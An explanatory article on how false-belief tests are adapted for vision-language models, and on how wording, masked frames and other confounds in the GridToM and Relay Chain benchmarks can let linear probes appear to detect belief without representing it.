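# Wording and image confounds in false-belief tests of vision-language models, and the controls for them

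## False-belief tests and linear probes

A false-belief test checks whether someone can work out what another person wrongly believes. Developmental psychologists devised it for young children as a measure of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to predict from them what people will do. Researchers have since given versions of it to infants, adults, apes and, more recently, AI systems, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. Researchers can also record the numbers a VLM computes on the way to its answer and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from those numbers what a character in the story believes. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has detected belief or something in the test materials that correlates with belief.

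### The unexpected transfer and its twin

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic false-belief test in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is away at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes home, and the right answer is the blue cupboard. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds in the original sample answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith staged the same plot in 1985 with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and their version became the best known.

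Without the transfer, a child could answer correctly about Maxi's belief by naming the chocolate's real location. After the transfer, that answer is wrong, because Maxi still believes the chocolate is in the original cupboard.

Most studies add a true-belief twin, the same story except that Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. Psychologists first added it to help interpret the youngest children's failures (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025, *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*). A child who fails the false-belief story but passes the twin can evidently follow the plot, so something else explains her failure. The twin also catches correct answers reached without reasoning about beliefs. For example, always naming the cupboard where the chocolate is not gives the right answer in every false-belief story with two cupboards, but the wrong answer in every true-belief one. *Assessing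 the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a nonverbal video test for brain-damaged patients that includes four true-belief trials alongside eight false-belief trials for this reason. Without them, a patient who had learned always to pick the box opposite the one the woman in the video pointed at would seem to reason competently about beliefs.

The simplest kind of twin does not rule out a subtler shortcut, which Schidelko and Rakoczy describe as a "perceptual access" rule. Under this rule, someone who does not see does not know and so acts wrongly, while someone who sees knows and so acts rightly. With two cupboards, acting wrongly can only mean going to the blue one. The rule therefore gives the right answer both when Maxi is away and when he stays in the kitchen throughout, without using the idea that Maxi represents the chocolate as being somewhere.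 It fails only when seeing and having a true belief do not go together, for instance when Maxi watches the transfer, goes out, and comes back to two closed cupboards. The rule then predicts a mistake because he cannot see the chocolate, although he knows where it is.

Researchers disagree about whether real children use this rule. Many children who have just learned to pass false-belief tasks begin to fail true-belief ones, and recover only at around age eight to ten. The psychologist William Fabricius and his colleagues take this as evidence for the rule. Schidelko and Rakoczy attribute the failures to the question, which strikes a child as oddly trivial when everybody watched the object move. They tested 165 children aged four to seven in a 2×2 design that varied the two suspected causes independently. Children scored below chance only where both were present. In *More Evidence for the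 Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026), a reply to Fabricius, Rakoczy and Schidelko concede that this main result fits both accounts to some degree. They rest their case on one of the four conditions, the only one with much power to decide between the accounts because their predictions differ there. The rule predicts that a child in this condition will get either the true-belief or the false-belief question wrong, but children mostly got both right. That analysis was formally exploratory, and Fabricius points out that the youngest children in the condition did not differ from chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko answer that he counted children who had not yet passed any false-belief task.

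AI models show similarly lopsided scores. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the frames and captions from their GridToM benchmark. It answered 100% of the first-order false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight language models on 192 variants of the classic story and found that larger models did better on false belief and worse on true belief. Prompts of the form "X thinks the book is in the…" also raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief ones, compared with "X goes to get the book from the…". A researcher who scored only the false-belief stories would have credited the models with social insight, when their accuracy was at least partly a response to the verb "thinks".

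### What is so, what Maxi sees, what he does not know, what he believes

In the classic pair of stories, several things change at once. A few more versions pull them apart.

| What happens | Where the chocolate is | Can Maxi see the kitchen? | What he does not know | Where he believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His mother moves it while he is out | green | no | that it has moved | blue (false) |
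| His mother moves it in front of him | green | yes | nothing that matters | green (true) |
| He is out, and nobody touches it | blue | no | whether anyone has touched it | blue (true) |
| He never learned where it was, and his mother moves it while he is out | green | no | where it is | no belief either way |
| His mother moves it while he is out, then phones him | green | no | nothing that matters | green (true) |

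The first two rows are the standard pair. The chocolate ends up in the green cupboard in both, but what Maxi sees, what he knows and what he believes all change together. The third and fourth rows show that ignorance does not entail false belief. In both, Maxi cannot see the kitchen and does not know something about the chocolate, but he has no false belief. In one, his old belief happens to still be correct, and in the other, he has no belief about the matter. The phone call in the last row shows that not seeing does not entail not knowing.

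The distinction matters because two benchmarks for VLMs use the word "belief" for different columns of the table. In GridToM, the question is which room one character believes another to be in, which is the last column. In Relay Chain, a benchmark introduced in *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026), the "belief" question is whether the protagonist saw the decisive event, which is the column about sight.

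### What an attention head computes

A VLM first splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Visual tokens are patches of the frames, and text tokens are words or parts of words. Li and colleagues write the result as one sequence of $m+n$ vectors, with $m$ visual tokens followed by $n$ text tokens. The model then applies the same operations to every vector in the sequence, whether it came from a patch that shows a closed door or from the word "closed".

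The sequence then passes through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer contains $H$ attention heads, small units that move information between positions. For every position, a head computes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, with larger weights where the content of the two positions matches in a way the head acquired in training. The output is a short vector of $D$ numbers. The layer maps the outputs of all its heads back to full width and adds them to the running vectors. Li and colleagues give this approximation:

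$$T_{l+1} = T_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{Attn}_l^h(P_l^h T_l)\, W_l^o$$

Here $T_l$ is the sequence as it enters layer $l$, $P_l^h$ projects it down into the space of head $h$, and $W_l^o$ maps the head's output back up.

A head's activation at the last token is the vector of $D$ numbers that the head outputs at the final position, before $W_l^o$ acts on it. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Researchers choose the last one because only it has access to every frame and the whole text, and because the model computes the first word of its answer there. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model in both studies, has 28 layers with 28 heads each, and every head outputs 128 numbers, so a single story yields 784 vectors.

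### How researchers train and score a probe

A probe belongs to one head. To train it, researchers run the model twice on each story, once with a statement that fits the correct answer ("Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard") and once with a statement that contradicts it ("Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the green cupboard"). They save the head's last-token activation each time and label the first 1 and the second 0. Then they fit a logistic regression, which turns an activation $x$ into a probability:

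$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x\theta + b)}}$$

The probe learns only the weights $\theta$, one for each of the $D$ numbers, and the constant $b$. Training adjusts them to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as the probe assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. Majumdar and colleagues add a second penalty on large weights ($L^2$ regularisation), which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. If $p$ exceeds one half, the probe outputs "fits".

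The probe draws one flat boundary through a space of $D$ dimensions, and $\theta$ is the direction perpendicular to it. Researchers later use the same direction for steering, adding a multiple of it to the activations to see whether the model's answers change. They keep the boundary flat because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from other information in the activations. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the distinction was already there in a fairly explicit form.

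Both teams fit their probes on 75% of the examples set aside for probing and score them on the remaining 25%. Every story supplies one statement of each kind, so the chance baseline is 50%. However, the best of hundreds of heads can score well above 50% by chance. On 100 held-out examples, the score of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the best of 784 such probes, if independent, would reach about 65%. Majumdar and colleagues report 78 to 94% for belief across four VLMs, well beyond what chance could explain.

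### Confounds

Testing a probe on held-out data can reveal that it has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a regularity running through the whole dataset, because the held-out quarter contains that regularity too.

Suppose somebody writes 100 true-belief and 100 false-belief captions about Maxi and trains a probe to tell the two kinds of story apart, a simpler label than the fit of a statement. Every false-belief caption contains the sentence "Maxi cannot see the kitchen", and every true-belief caption has "Maxi can see the kitchen" instead. Suppose also that one number in some head's activation is 1 if the word "cannot" has occurred and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives this number a weight of 10, ignores all the others and sets $b$ to −5 will assign a false-belief probability of 0.993 to each false-belief story and 0.007 to each true-belief story. It scores 100% on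 the held-out captions by detecting only the word "cannot".

The word "cannot" is a confound here, meaning a feature that varies with belief in the data, so that a probe can use it in place of belief. New captions would reveal that the probe relies on this word. "Maxi cannot see the kitchen, and nobody touches the chocolate" describes a true belief, but the probe would classify it as false with the same confidence as before. "Maxi is at the playground when his mother moves the chocolate" describes a false belief without using "cannot", and the probe would classify it as true. The probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on a set where "cannot" appeared in half of the true-belief captions and half of the false-belief captions. But on the original set, it scores the same as a probe that had found a real representation of Maxi's belief.

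The presence of a confound does not prove that the probe uses it. The model may also represent belief, and the probe may draw on that representation, on the confound, or on both. Confounds can also be visual. If the false-belief stories came with frames in which part of the scene is blacked out, the probe could separate the classes by the dark patches. Even with wording and images matched, sight and ignorance still vary with belief in the first two rows of the table, so the probe could separate them if the model applies the perceptual access rule internally. Separation on that basis would support the claim that the model registers what the protagonist can see, but not the claim that it represents what she believes.

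## How the probe's training pairs are built, and what differs between them

A confound helps a probe only if it differs between the inputs labelled 1 and the inputs labelled 0. A sentence that appears in both members of a pair cannot, on its own, help a linear classifier tell them apart. Identifying what a belief probe could have learned therefore requires knowing which frames and words went into each member. Relay Chain borrows its grid-world format from GridToM, and the two benchmarks build their pairs by similar rules, but their confounds are in different places.

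### GridToM: one door, open or closed

GridToM adapts the unexpected-transfer test by replacing the chocolate with an agent that changes rooms. Each story takes place on a grid of 10 by 7 cells, seen from above, with a corridor, three coloured rooms and two triangles as agents. In the example that Li and colleagues print in full, the white agent walks into the red room and shuts the door while the yellow agent, the protagonist, watches from the corridor. The yellow agent then enters the green room. The white agent leaves the red room, enters the purple room and shuts the door. The question is which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in. The answer is purple if the yellow agent left the green door open, because it saw the move, and red if it closed the door.

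Li and colleagues drew 27 maps and varied the agents' starting positions (two), their orientations (two) and the order they enter the rooms (six), which gives 27 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 648 basic stories. A script renders each story once with the protagonist's door open and once with it closed, producing 1,296 video-text pairs. Each video has about 40 frames, and the models receive seven of them.

When the whole grid is visible, the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story differ only in whether that door is closed. Their captions differ only where they mention the door and what follows from it. In the false-belief caption, the yellow agent closes the door and therefore "cannot see anything happening outside the green room", while in the true-belief caption it leaves the door open and can see everything. Both captions then describe the white agent's move to the purple room, so the false-belief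 caption includes both the move and the fact that the yellow agent missed it.

Each story has two statements for the probe, "The white agent is now in the purple room" and "The white agent is now in the red room". Neither mentions the yellow agent or its beliefs. Li and colleagues label a statement "belief true" if it matches what the yellow agent believes, so in the false-belief story the "belief true" statement describes the grid incorrectly.

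In a true-belief story, the members of a pair differ only in the statement. Both use the omniscient video, which shows the whole grid, because the protagonist can see everything that matters. In a false-belief story, the positive member uses the protagonist's view and its annotations, while the negative member uses the omniscient view. Once an agent has closed a door, Li and colleagues mask everything beyond it in that agent's view. They change the view deliberately because they are looking for attention heads that respond to "perspective separation" (telling what one agent perceives from what the whole scene contains) as well as to belief, and they put both under one label.

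As a result, masked frames occur only with the label 1. On a set with equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief pairs, a probe that detected only masking would correctly classify every false-belief input and half of the true-belief inputs, for an accuracy of 75%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of how AI systems model human mental states, write that GridToM's design makes evaluation focus purely on perspective separation and belief reasoning. This claim is easier to defend for the benchmark's questions, which always give the model the omniscient material, than for the probe's training pairs, where the view changes with the label.

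The written description also does not specify which statement accompanies each view in a false-belief pair. If both members use "The white agent is now in the red room", the statement matches the masked frames, which last show the white agent going into the red room, but not the full frames, which show it moving on to the purple room. A head that only checked statements against images would then get this pair right, and the true-belief pair too, without representing the yellow agent's point of view. If the negative member uses "purple" instead, each statement matches its own frames and this check no longer separates the members, but the masking still reveals the label.

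GridToM also has second-order questions, about what the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes. For these, Li and colleagues keep the view the same and vary only the statement, so the second-order pairs are cleaner than the first-order ones. Their labels need checking, though, because the answer looks swapped in both true-belief examples that Li and colleagues print. In one, the white agent sees on its way to the purple room that the green door is open, so it should expect the yellow agent to think "purple", but the printed answer is "red". This may be a slip in the figure rather than the data.

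### Relay Chain: two levers, two gates and a traveller

Majumdar and colleagues wanted a task in which an agent's beliefs should affect its actions. On an 11-by-11 grid, two agents each operate a lever that opens one gate. A third agent, the traveller, has to pass through both gates to reach a goal. A lever-holder should let go once the traveller is through. If it lets go too early, the gate closes on the traveller and the team fails, while holding on too long only wastes time. The right action therefore depends on whether the lever-holder has seen the traveller cross.

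Agents can see up to five cells away, which Majumdar and colleagues count in steps along rows and columns. In the true-belief layout, the protagonist's lever is at most five steps from the gate it controls. In the false-belief layout, the lever is further away, and the crossing happens in what they call the fog of war. When the protagonist is the traveller, they place the traveller within or beyond sight of the next gate. Everything else stays the same, which they confirm by comparing digital fingerprints of the rest of the scene in the two layouts.

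GridToM hides an event by putting a door in front of the protagonist, while Relay Chain moves the protagonist away. The two layouts of a Relay Chain scenario therefore show the protagonist in different places, so they look different even in the oracle view, which shows everything.

The benchmark has 444 scenario bases: 144 with the first lever-holder as protagonist, 150 with the second and 150 with the traveller. Each base exists in both layouts, giving 888 cases for every type of question. The decisive event happens in 300 bases, called success scenarios. In the other 144, called counter scenarios, the traveller stalls three cells before the gate or a lever-holder fails to act in time, while what the protagonist can see is unchanged. GridToM has no comparable scenarios, because its white agent always moves and a closed door always means a false belief.

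Majumdar and colleagues ask three questions for each case and use a script to compute the correct answers from the layout and the outcome. The answers for a lever-holder are as follows.

| Question | Event happens, lever near | Event happens, lever far | No event, lever near | No event, lever far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: does the protagonist see the event? | yes | no | no | no |
| Intent: should it release the lever now? | yes | no | no | no |
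| Knowledge: can it tell whether the event happened? | yes | no | yes | no |

The belief and intent questions have the same answer in all four situations, although one is about sight and the other about action. Only the knowledge answer depends on the layout alone. For lever-holders, the script computes it from whether the protagonist can see the traveller.

The "belief" question is about sight, so the answer "no" does not imply a false belief. Unlike Maxi, who put the chocolate away himself, a lever-holder who cannot see the gate may have no opinion about where the traveller is. In a worked example in one of Majumdar and colleagues' prompts, the agent in the "FalseBelief case" does not know whether the traveller has crossed. In a counter scenario with a distant lever, there is no hidden event for the protagonist to be wrong about. "False belief" in Relay Chain therefore refers to a layout,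 and a probe could separate the training pairs perfectly without any representation of a mistaken belief.

### A false-belief pair taken apart

For the belief probe, Majumdar and colleagues pair statements such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing" with their negations. In false-belief scenarios, the captions can differ too, although the description of the method suggests that only the statement changes. The caption on the matching side follows the protagonist's view instead of the state of the world.

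If the text on the matching side reported that the traveller had crossed, the model would read a fact that the protagonist does not know, next to a label meant to represent the protagonist's perspective. Writing the text from the protagonist's side avoids this, but the two members of the pair then describe the scene from different points of view, and the point of view always changes with the label.

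In an appendix, Majumdar and colleagues list three asymmetries that a probe could exploit instead of belief. The first is lexical, because the matching captions in false-belief scenarios contain an ignorance clause, a sentence saying that the protagonist cannot see or does not know something. The second is the visual contrast between the protagonist view's fogged frames and the oracle view's full frames. The third is a "distributional" gap between those two sets of frames.

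They don't print a complete caption, so the table below is a reconstruction. The ignorance clause follows the wording of the worked example mentioned above, the statements follow the one quoted in the method description, and the rest of the caption text is a guess.

| Part of the input | Member labelled 1 | Member labelled 0 | What kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | protagonist view, with fog over everything more than five steps away | oracle view, with the whole grid visible | visual asymmetry |
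| The frames as a collection | all fogged | none fogged | distributional asymmetry |
| Caption (reconstructed) | "The lever-holder holds its lever. It cannot see the gate and does not know whether the traveller has crossed." | "The lever-holder holds its lever. The traveller crosses the gate." | lexical asymmetry: only one side has the ignorance clause |
| Statement (reconstructed) | "The protagonist did not see the traveller crossing." | "The protagonist saw the traveller crossing." | the intended difference |

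Majumdar and colleagues do not define the distributional gap further, but presumably they mean that the two collections of frames differ statistically in ways beyond the fog itself. Fogged frames show fewer agents and gates, have larger uniform areas and change less from one frame to the next. Any of these differences could shift a head's activation at the last token, even if the head carries no information about fog as such. In practice, the visual and distributional asymmetries are present or absent together, because using the same view on both sides removes both.

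Judging by the reconstruction, the pairs may also differ in a way that is not on their list. If the other caption follows the state of the world, it probably reports the crossing, which the caption written from the protagonist's view cannot do. The two captions would then differ in a sentence about the event as well as in the sentence about ignorance. Checking this requires the data. AnnaLeee has posted GridToM's annotation file on Hugging Face, in the repository *GridToM*. Majumdar and colleagues promise to release Relay Chain once a venue accepts their paper.

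The two benchmarks also place the ignorance clause differently. In GridToM's printed examples, each story has one caption and two statements. If the probe's inputs follow that format, "cannot see anything" distinguishes false-belief stories from true-belief ones but appears in both members of a false-belief pair. In Relay Chain it appears in only one member, so a probe for matching statements can use it directly to tell the two members apart.

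How much that matters depends on what the classifier learns to separate, which Majumdar and colleagues describe in more than one way. In their method section, each scenario has two separately labelled activations. In an appendix, the training input is instead the difference between the two activations, which largely cancels what they share and keeps what differs, including the fog and the clause. Elsewhere they refer to a probe on the difference between true-belief and false-belief activations, and to shuffling "TB/FB labels" in a control. If the probe had to tell the two layouts apart, the distance between lever and gate would be enough to solve the task. The calculations that follow use the method section's version because it is the most explicit.

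### What a successful probe could be picking up

A probe that separates such pairs might be responding to any of several things. These would not all produce the same accuracy, and for Relay Chain's belief question one can estimate the accuracy each would produce.

The calculation assumes that all 888 cases go into one pool, giving 1,776 inputs. The probes use half of the bases, but Majumdar and colleagues split them so that the proportions stay the same. The calculation also assumes that false-belief pairs look like the one in the table, even in counter scenarios; that both inputs in a true-belief pair use oracle frames and have no ignorance clause, as in GridToM; and that the captions reveal nothing else that would help.

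| What the probe responds to | Accuracy on the belief pairs |
|---|---|
| The ignorance clause | 75% |
| The masking in the frames | 75% |
| The wording of the statement ("did not see" against "saw") | 66% |
| Scene geometry: how far the protagonist stands from the gate | 50% |
| Perceptual access: whether the protagonist could see the event | 50% |
| Agreement between the statement and perceptual access | 84% |
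| Agreement between the statement and what the frames show | 83% |
| Agreement between the statement and what the protagonist saw | 100% |

The 66% for wording comes from the counter scenarios. With success scenarios alone, "did not see" would match as often as "saw", so the wording of the statement would not help a probe. But the correct answer to the belief question is "no" in every counter scenario, which makes the negated statement the matching one in 588 of the 888 cases. A probe that responded only to the negation would get both members of those 588 pairs right and both members of the other 300 wrong. For belief, 50% is therefore too low a bar for saying that a probe has found anything about the protagonist. The knowledge question does not have this problem, because its answers are half "yes" and half "no".

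Geometry and perceptual access alone score 50% because they are the same in both members of a pair. They help only if the model compares them with the statement. "The protagonist saw the traveller crossing" fits a lever near the gate, and the negated statement fits a distant one. A linear probe cannot make that comparison from separate features, since no weighted sum of "the lever is near" and "the statement contains 'saw'" is high exactly when the two match. If a probe responds to the match, the model must have computed it already. That would be a more interesting finding than a fog detector, but the model could compute the match with a rule about distances, without representing anything like another agent's point of view. That rule would score 84%, because it fails in the 144 true-belief counter cases, where the protagonist has a clear view of a crossing that never happens.

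The row about the frames covers the Relay Chain version of checking statements against images. A head could treat "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing" as "the traveller crossed" and compare that with the frames. Fogged frames show no crossing, so the negated statement fits. The oracle frames of a success scenario show the traveller getting through, so "saw" fits, which is right for the near layout but wrong for the far one. The head would therefore get 300 of the 1,776 inputs wrong and still be 83% accurate.

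Adding the clause, the masking and the wording to this check would not raise the score. Inputs with oracle frames of a crossing and the word "saw" are labelled 1 if the lever is near and 0 if it is far, with 300 of each. Only information about where the protagonist stands, or what it can see from there, distinguishes the two groups. Majumdar and colleagues report 94.5% for Gemma-4 and 93.3% for InternVL2.5. If their pairs are as assumed here, the surface confounds alone cannot explain those two results. Qwen2-VL, at 81.5%, and LLaVA-NeXT, at 78.1%, are below the 83% mark, although Qwen2-VL's best head reaches 100% in a separate analysis in the appendix.

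Majumdar and colleagues state their rule about the protagonist's view only for false-belief scenarios, so it is an assumption that the matching side of the true-belief pairs does not use that view. If it did, it would be fogged too, because an agent that sees five steps in each direction sees at most 61 of the 121 cells, even from the middle of the grid. Fog would then appear in every input labelled 1 and in none labelled 0, and a probe could score 100% by detecting the fog.

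In the last row of the table, the probe has found what Majumdar and colleagues call belief. In that case, the model tracks whether the event happened and whether the protagonist could see it, and compares the result with the statement. A probe for whether the statement matches what the protagonist believes would need different labels. GridToM's labels do concern the content of a belief, namely which room the yellow agent thinks the white agent is in. But the yellow agent always believes what it last saw, so a model that tracked only where the yellow agent last saw the white one would assign the same labels.

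## Wording that gives the answer away

Majumdar and colleagues count the ignorance clause as one lexical difference between captions, but it combines several. The clause describes what the protagonist can see or know, which a caption without it may not do. It is also negative ("cannot" rather than "can"), makes the caption longer and may include a mental verb such as "know". The statement that follows the caption can also contain its own negation. A probe could rely on any of these five cues, and a rewrite that removes one may leave the others in place.

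### What a word counter could do

A classifier that uses only word counts can measure how much the wording gives away. It is a logistic regression, like a probe, but its inputs are the number of times each word occurs in the caption and the statement. These counts leave out the frames and the word order, so they don't show who fails to see what. Anything the classifier gets right therefore requires no understanding of the story.

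The GridToM column below is based on the one pair of first-order captions that Li and colleagues print, and on the assumption that both members of a probe pair have the same caption. The Relay Chain column is based on the assumption that the clause resembles the worked example in Majumdar and colleagues' prompts, which uses "cannot" for the lever-holder's view of the gate and "does not know" for the crossing.

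| Cue | GridToM, first-order pairs | Relay Chain, belief pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about what the protagonist can see or know | in every caption | only in the false-belief caption labelled 1 |
| Polarity of that sentence | "can see everything" in true-belief stories, "cannot see anything" in false-belief ones | negative wherever it occurs |
| Length | true-belief caption two words longer, no difference within a pair | probably longer where the clause occurs |
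| Mental verb | "see" equally often in both stories, none in the statements | "saw" in both statements, "know" only in the clause |
| Negation in the statement | none | in one of the two statements |

In GridToM, a word counter can separate false-belief stories from true-belief ones without error, because only the false-belief caption contains "cannot" and "anything". Counting all negations would not work, because the true-belief caption also has one (the yellow agent "does not close the green door"). Caption length would work if every caption follows the same template.

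The probe classifies whether a statement matches the yellow agent's belief. "Cannot" occurs in both members of a false-belief pair, and "purple" names the matching room in one version of the story and the contradicting room in the other. Every word is therefore equally common under both labels, so a regression on word counts learns weights of zero and scores 50%.

To do better, a linear classifier would need a rule that combines the caption and the statement. If the caption contains "cannot", a statement matches when it names the room the white agent entered first. Otherwise, it matches when it names the room the agent entered last. The classifier cannot build this rule from separate word counts, but a probe could read off the result if the model had already computed it.

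In Relay Chain, the word counter needs no such rule. Counting "cannot" in the caption detects the clause and gives 75%. If "know" and caption length both vary with the clause, using either one would also give 75%, so the score would not show which cue was used. Negation in the statement gives 66% by itself and does not raise the 75%. Majumdar and colleagues' symmetric rewrite adds an "able-to-see" clause to the other caption, so both captions have a clause and perhaps similar lengths, but one clause is still negative and the other affirmative.

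Length could also matter for a reason unrelated to counting. The probe uses the activation at the last token, and every extra word moves that token further from the frames and gives the attention heads more text to average over. The activation could therefore shift even if the extra words were irrelevant to the story.

### Shortcut or premise?

A reader who is told that Maxi does not know about the move can legitimately conclude that he will look in the blue cupboard, if the reader combines this ignorance clause with the rest of the story to work out what Maxi believes. The clause is a shortcut when its presence settles the answer whatever else happens in the story. These two uses lead to different conclusions when a story contains an ignorance clause but nobody touches the chocolate while Maxi is out. A reader who used the clause as a premise would notice that Maxi's belief is true, but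 the word counter would not detect this.

GridToM's false-belief caption mentions both the shut door and the blocked view, so one can split it into two captions for the same events. Both begin with the yellow agent watching the white agent go into the red room. They continue as follows:

- *Ignorance stated:* "The yellow agent enters the green room. It cannot see anything happening outside. The white agent moves to the purple room."
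- *Door only:* "The yellow agent enters the green room and closes the door. The white agent moves to the purple room."

With the door-only caption, the reader has to work out that a closed door blocks the view, that the yellow agent therefore missed the move, and that it still believes what it last saw. The other caption states that the view is blocked, but the reader still has to work out the belief by finding the room where the yellow agent last saw the white one. For GridToM's question, the clause about the view therefore makes the task easier without giving the answer.

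The same kind of sentence gives away more in Relay Chain, because two of the three questions are about sight and knowledge. "Cannot see the gate" answers the belief question, and "does not know whether the traveller has crossed" answers the knowledge question. Only the intent question still requires inference. A caption equivalent to the door-only one would give just the layout ("the lever is ten steps from the gate"), and the reader would have to compare that distance with the five-step range of sight.

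But stating what a character can see is not always a flaw. Li and colleagues tested twelve people on GridToM after explaining that closed doors block the view. The participants answered 99.9% of the first-order true-belief questions correctly with video and captions, but only 84.6% with video alone. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to the true-belief scenes, which defy physical intuition because an agent can see everything through one open doorway. False-belief accuracy stayed at 99.8% without the captions. People evidently benefited from reading "can see everything", which states an odd rule of this grid world, but did not need "cannot see anything", because seeing a shut door was enough.

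Leaving out the sentences about sight would not stop the word counter from telling the two stories apart either. In the rest of the printed captions, "closes" occurs four times in the false-belief story and three times in the true-belief one, and "closed" replaces "open" near the end. Captions that describe different situations have to differ in some word, but a benchmark can vary the wording so that no single word always accompanies false belief.

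In a probing study, the model may also use the clause to work out what the protagonist believes, while the probe uses only the clause's wording as a shortcut.

### What such wording does to models' answers

The evidence that wording of this kind matters comes from experiments in which several teams changed the text and counted how often models answered correctly or chose a particular object. No team trained a probe in these wording experiments, so the results cannot show what a belief probe responds to.

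A probe can also detect a distinction that hardly affects a model's answers. When Li and colleagues gave models only the captions, Llama-3.3-70B answered every first-order false-belief question correctly and every true-belief question incorrectly. It named the room the white agent had entered first, whether the caption contained "cannot see anything" or "can see everything". LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 40.8% on true belief and 56.4% on false belief but never got both versions of the same story right. Because the two versions have opposite answers, it must have named the same room in both versions of about 97% of the stories. With the frames added, the figure is still about 94%. Yet Li and colleagues' probes found many attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Video that separated their training pairs well, though the masked frames may have helped.

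#### Separating the cues

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) separated such cues in an early experiment, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to fill in what she loves eating. GPT-4 gave the right answer, ice cream, only 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90% when the story added that she "looks at the container and recognizes what is inside". Changing the ending to "recognizes what it says" kept the length about the same but lowered accuracy to 27%, so the extra words alone explain little. With "visualizes what is inside", which mentions a mental state but not the crucial fact, accuracy was 56%. Roughly half of the gain therefore came with a mental verb that did not settle the question. GPT-4 is long out of date, but few later studies separate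 these cues as carefully.

#### Stating what a character does not know

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, tested an ignorance clause by putting "[name] does not know that" before every event a character had missed, using stories annotated with who perceived each event. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially, and accuracy on true-belief questions did not fall in any model. Jeon and Lee conclude that models can disregard facts a character does not know if the text explicitly says the character does not know them.

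The result fits that reading, but it would also fit a model that reacted only to the added phrase. In a true-belief story the character sees the object move, so the phrase is not added to the sentence about the move. The phrase therefore almost perfectly predicts a false belief, and the true-belief stories do not test whether it can mislead the model.

Some of Jeon and Lee's other results are more informative because the added text in those tests was the same for both kinds of story. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a set of general rules on ToMi, a benchmark of short template-based stories about moved objects. One rule was that characters who leave a place no longer know what happens there.

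| How the model answered | False belief, without → with rules | True belief, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 64.6% → 71.5% | 69.8% → 48.3% |
| Reasoning step by step | 55.3% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 48.0% |
| Making a plan first | 59.2% → 61.7% | 73.1% → 73.5% |

In two of the three set-ups, correct rules about who knows what made the model better on false belief and much worse on true belief. One would expect this if mentioning ignorance made the model more likely to give false-belief answers in general.

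Jeon and Lee's robustness check supports the same conclusion. They replaced a helpful instruction with "Completely ignore what {character} thinks", and GPT-3.5-Turbo still got 76.7% of ToMi's false-belief questions right. With the irrelevant sentence "It's a beautiful day", it got 57.8%. Accuracy across all questions, however, was about the same with both prompts (71.3% and 70.7%), so merely mentioning the character's thoughts seems to have changed which questions the model got right.

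PICTURE is a prompting method that asks the model to write out what the character does and does not know before it answers. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on ToMi, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.3% to 90.5% on false belief and from 70.5% to 91.1% on true belief. A bias towards false belief could not by itself produce both gains. But on FANToM, a benchmark of group conversations that one speaker leaves and later rejoins, false-belief accuracy rose from 76.8% to 91.5% while true-belief accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.6%.

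The answers also follow a statement of ignorance when it is wrong. In one story, Emma watches Alexander move the peas and then leaves the room. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that she did not know about the move because she had left before it happened, and answered accordingly. So models can use such a statement as a premise, and it can also bias them, depending on the model, the prompt and the benchmark.

#### "Thinks" against "looks for"

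Trott, Taylor and colleagues studied stories that, like the door-only caption, imply ignorance without stating it (*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, 2026). A character is either absent or present when somebody moves an object, as in the story of Maxi and its twin. The 192 passages are 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, taken from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). The versions differ in whether the character is present, how the last sentence is worded, which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions most recently.

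The researchers gave each passage to 41 open-weight language models and compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word. If a model assigns 0.3 to "box", where the object started, and 0.1 to "basket", where it ended up, the odds are three to one in favour of the box. Across all models, having the character witness the move multiplied these odds by about 0.22. But only 14 of the 41 models, when tested individually, responded reliably to whether the character was there. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 human participants.

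The verb also affected the answers. Some passages ended with the character thinking or believing that the object was in a certain place, and others with the character looking for it there. Both people and models favoured the false-belief answer more after "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found the same effect in 17 models. "Thinks" is a non-factive verb, so "John thinks the book is in the box" can be true even when the book is elsewhere. People may often choose it when they doubt what the other person believes, and a model could learn that association from text alone. Trott and colleagues found that the verb's effect on people was within the range they saw in models, while the effect of the character's presence was larger in people than in any model. They conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain the first effect in people but not the second.

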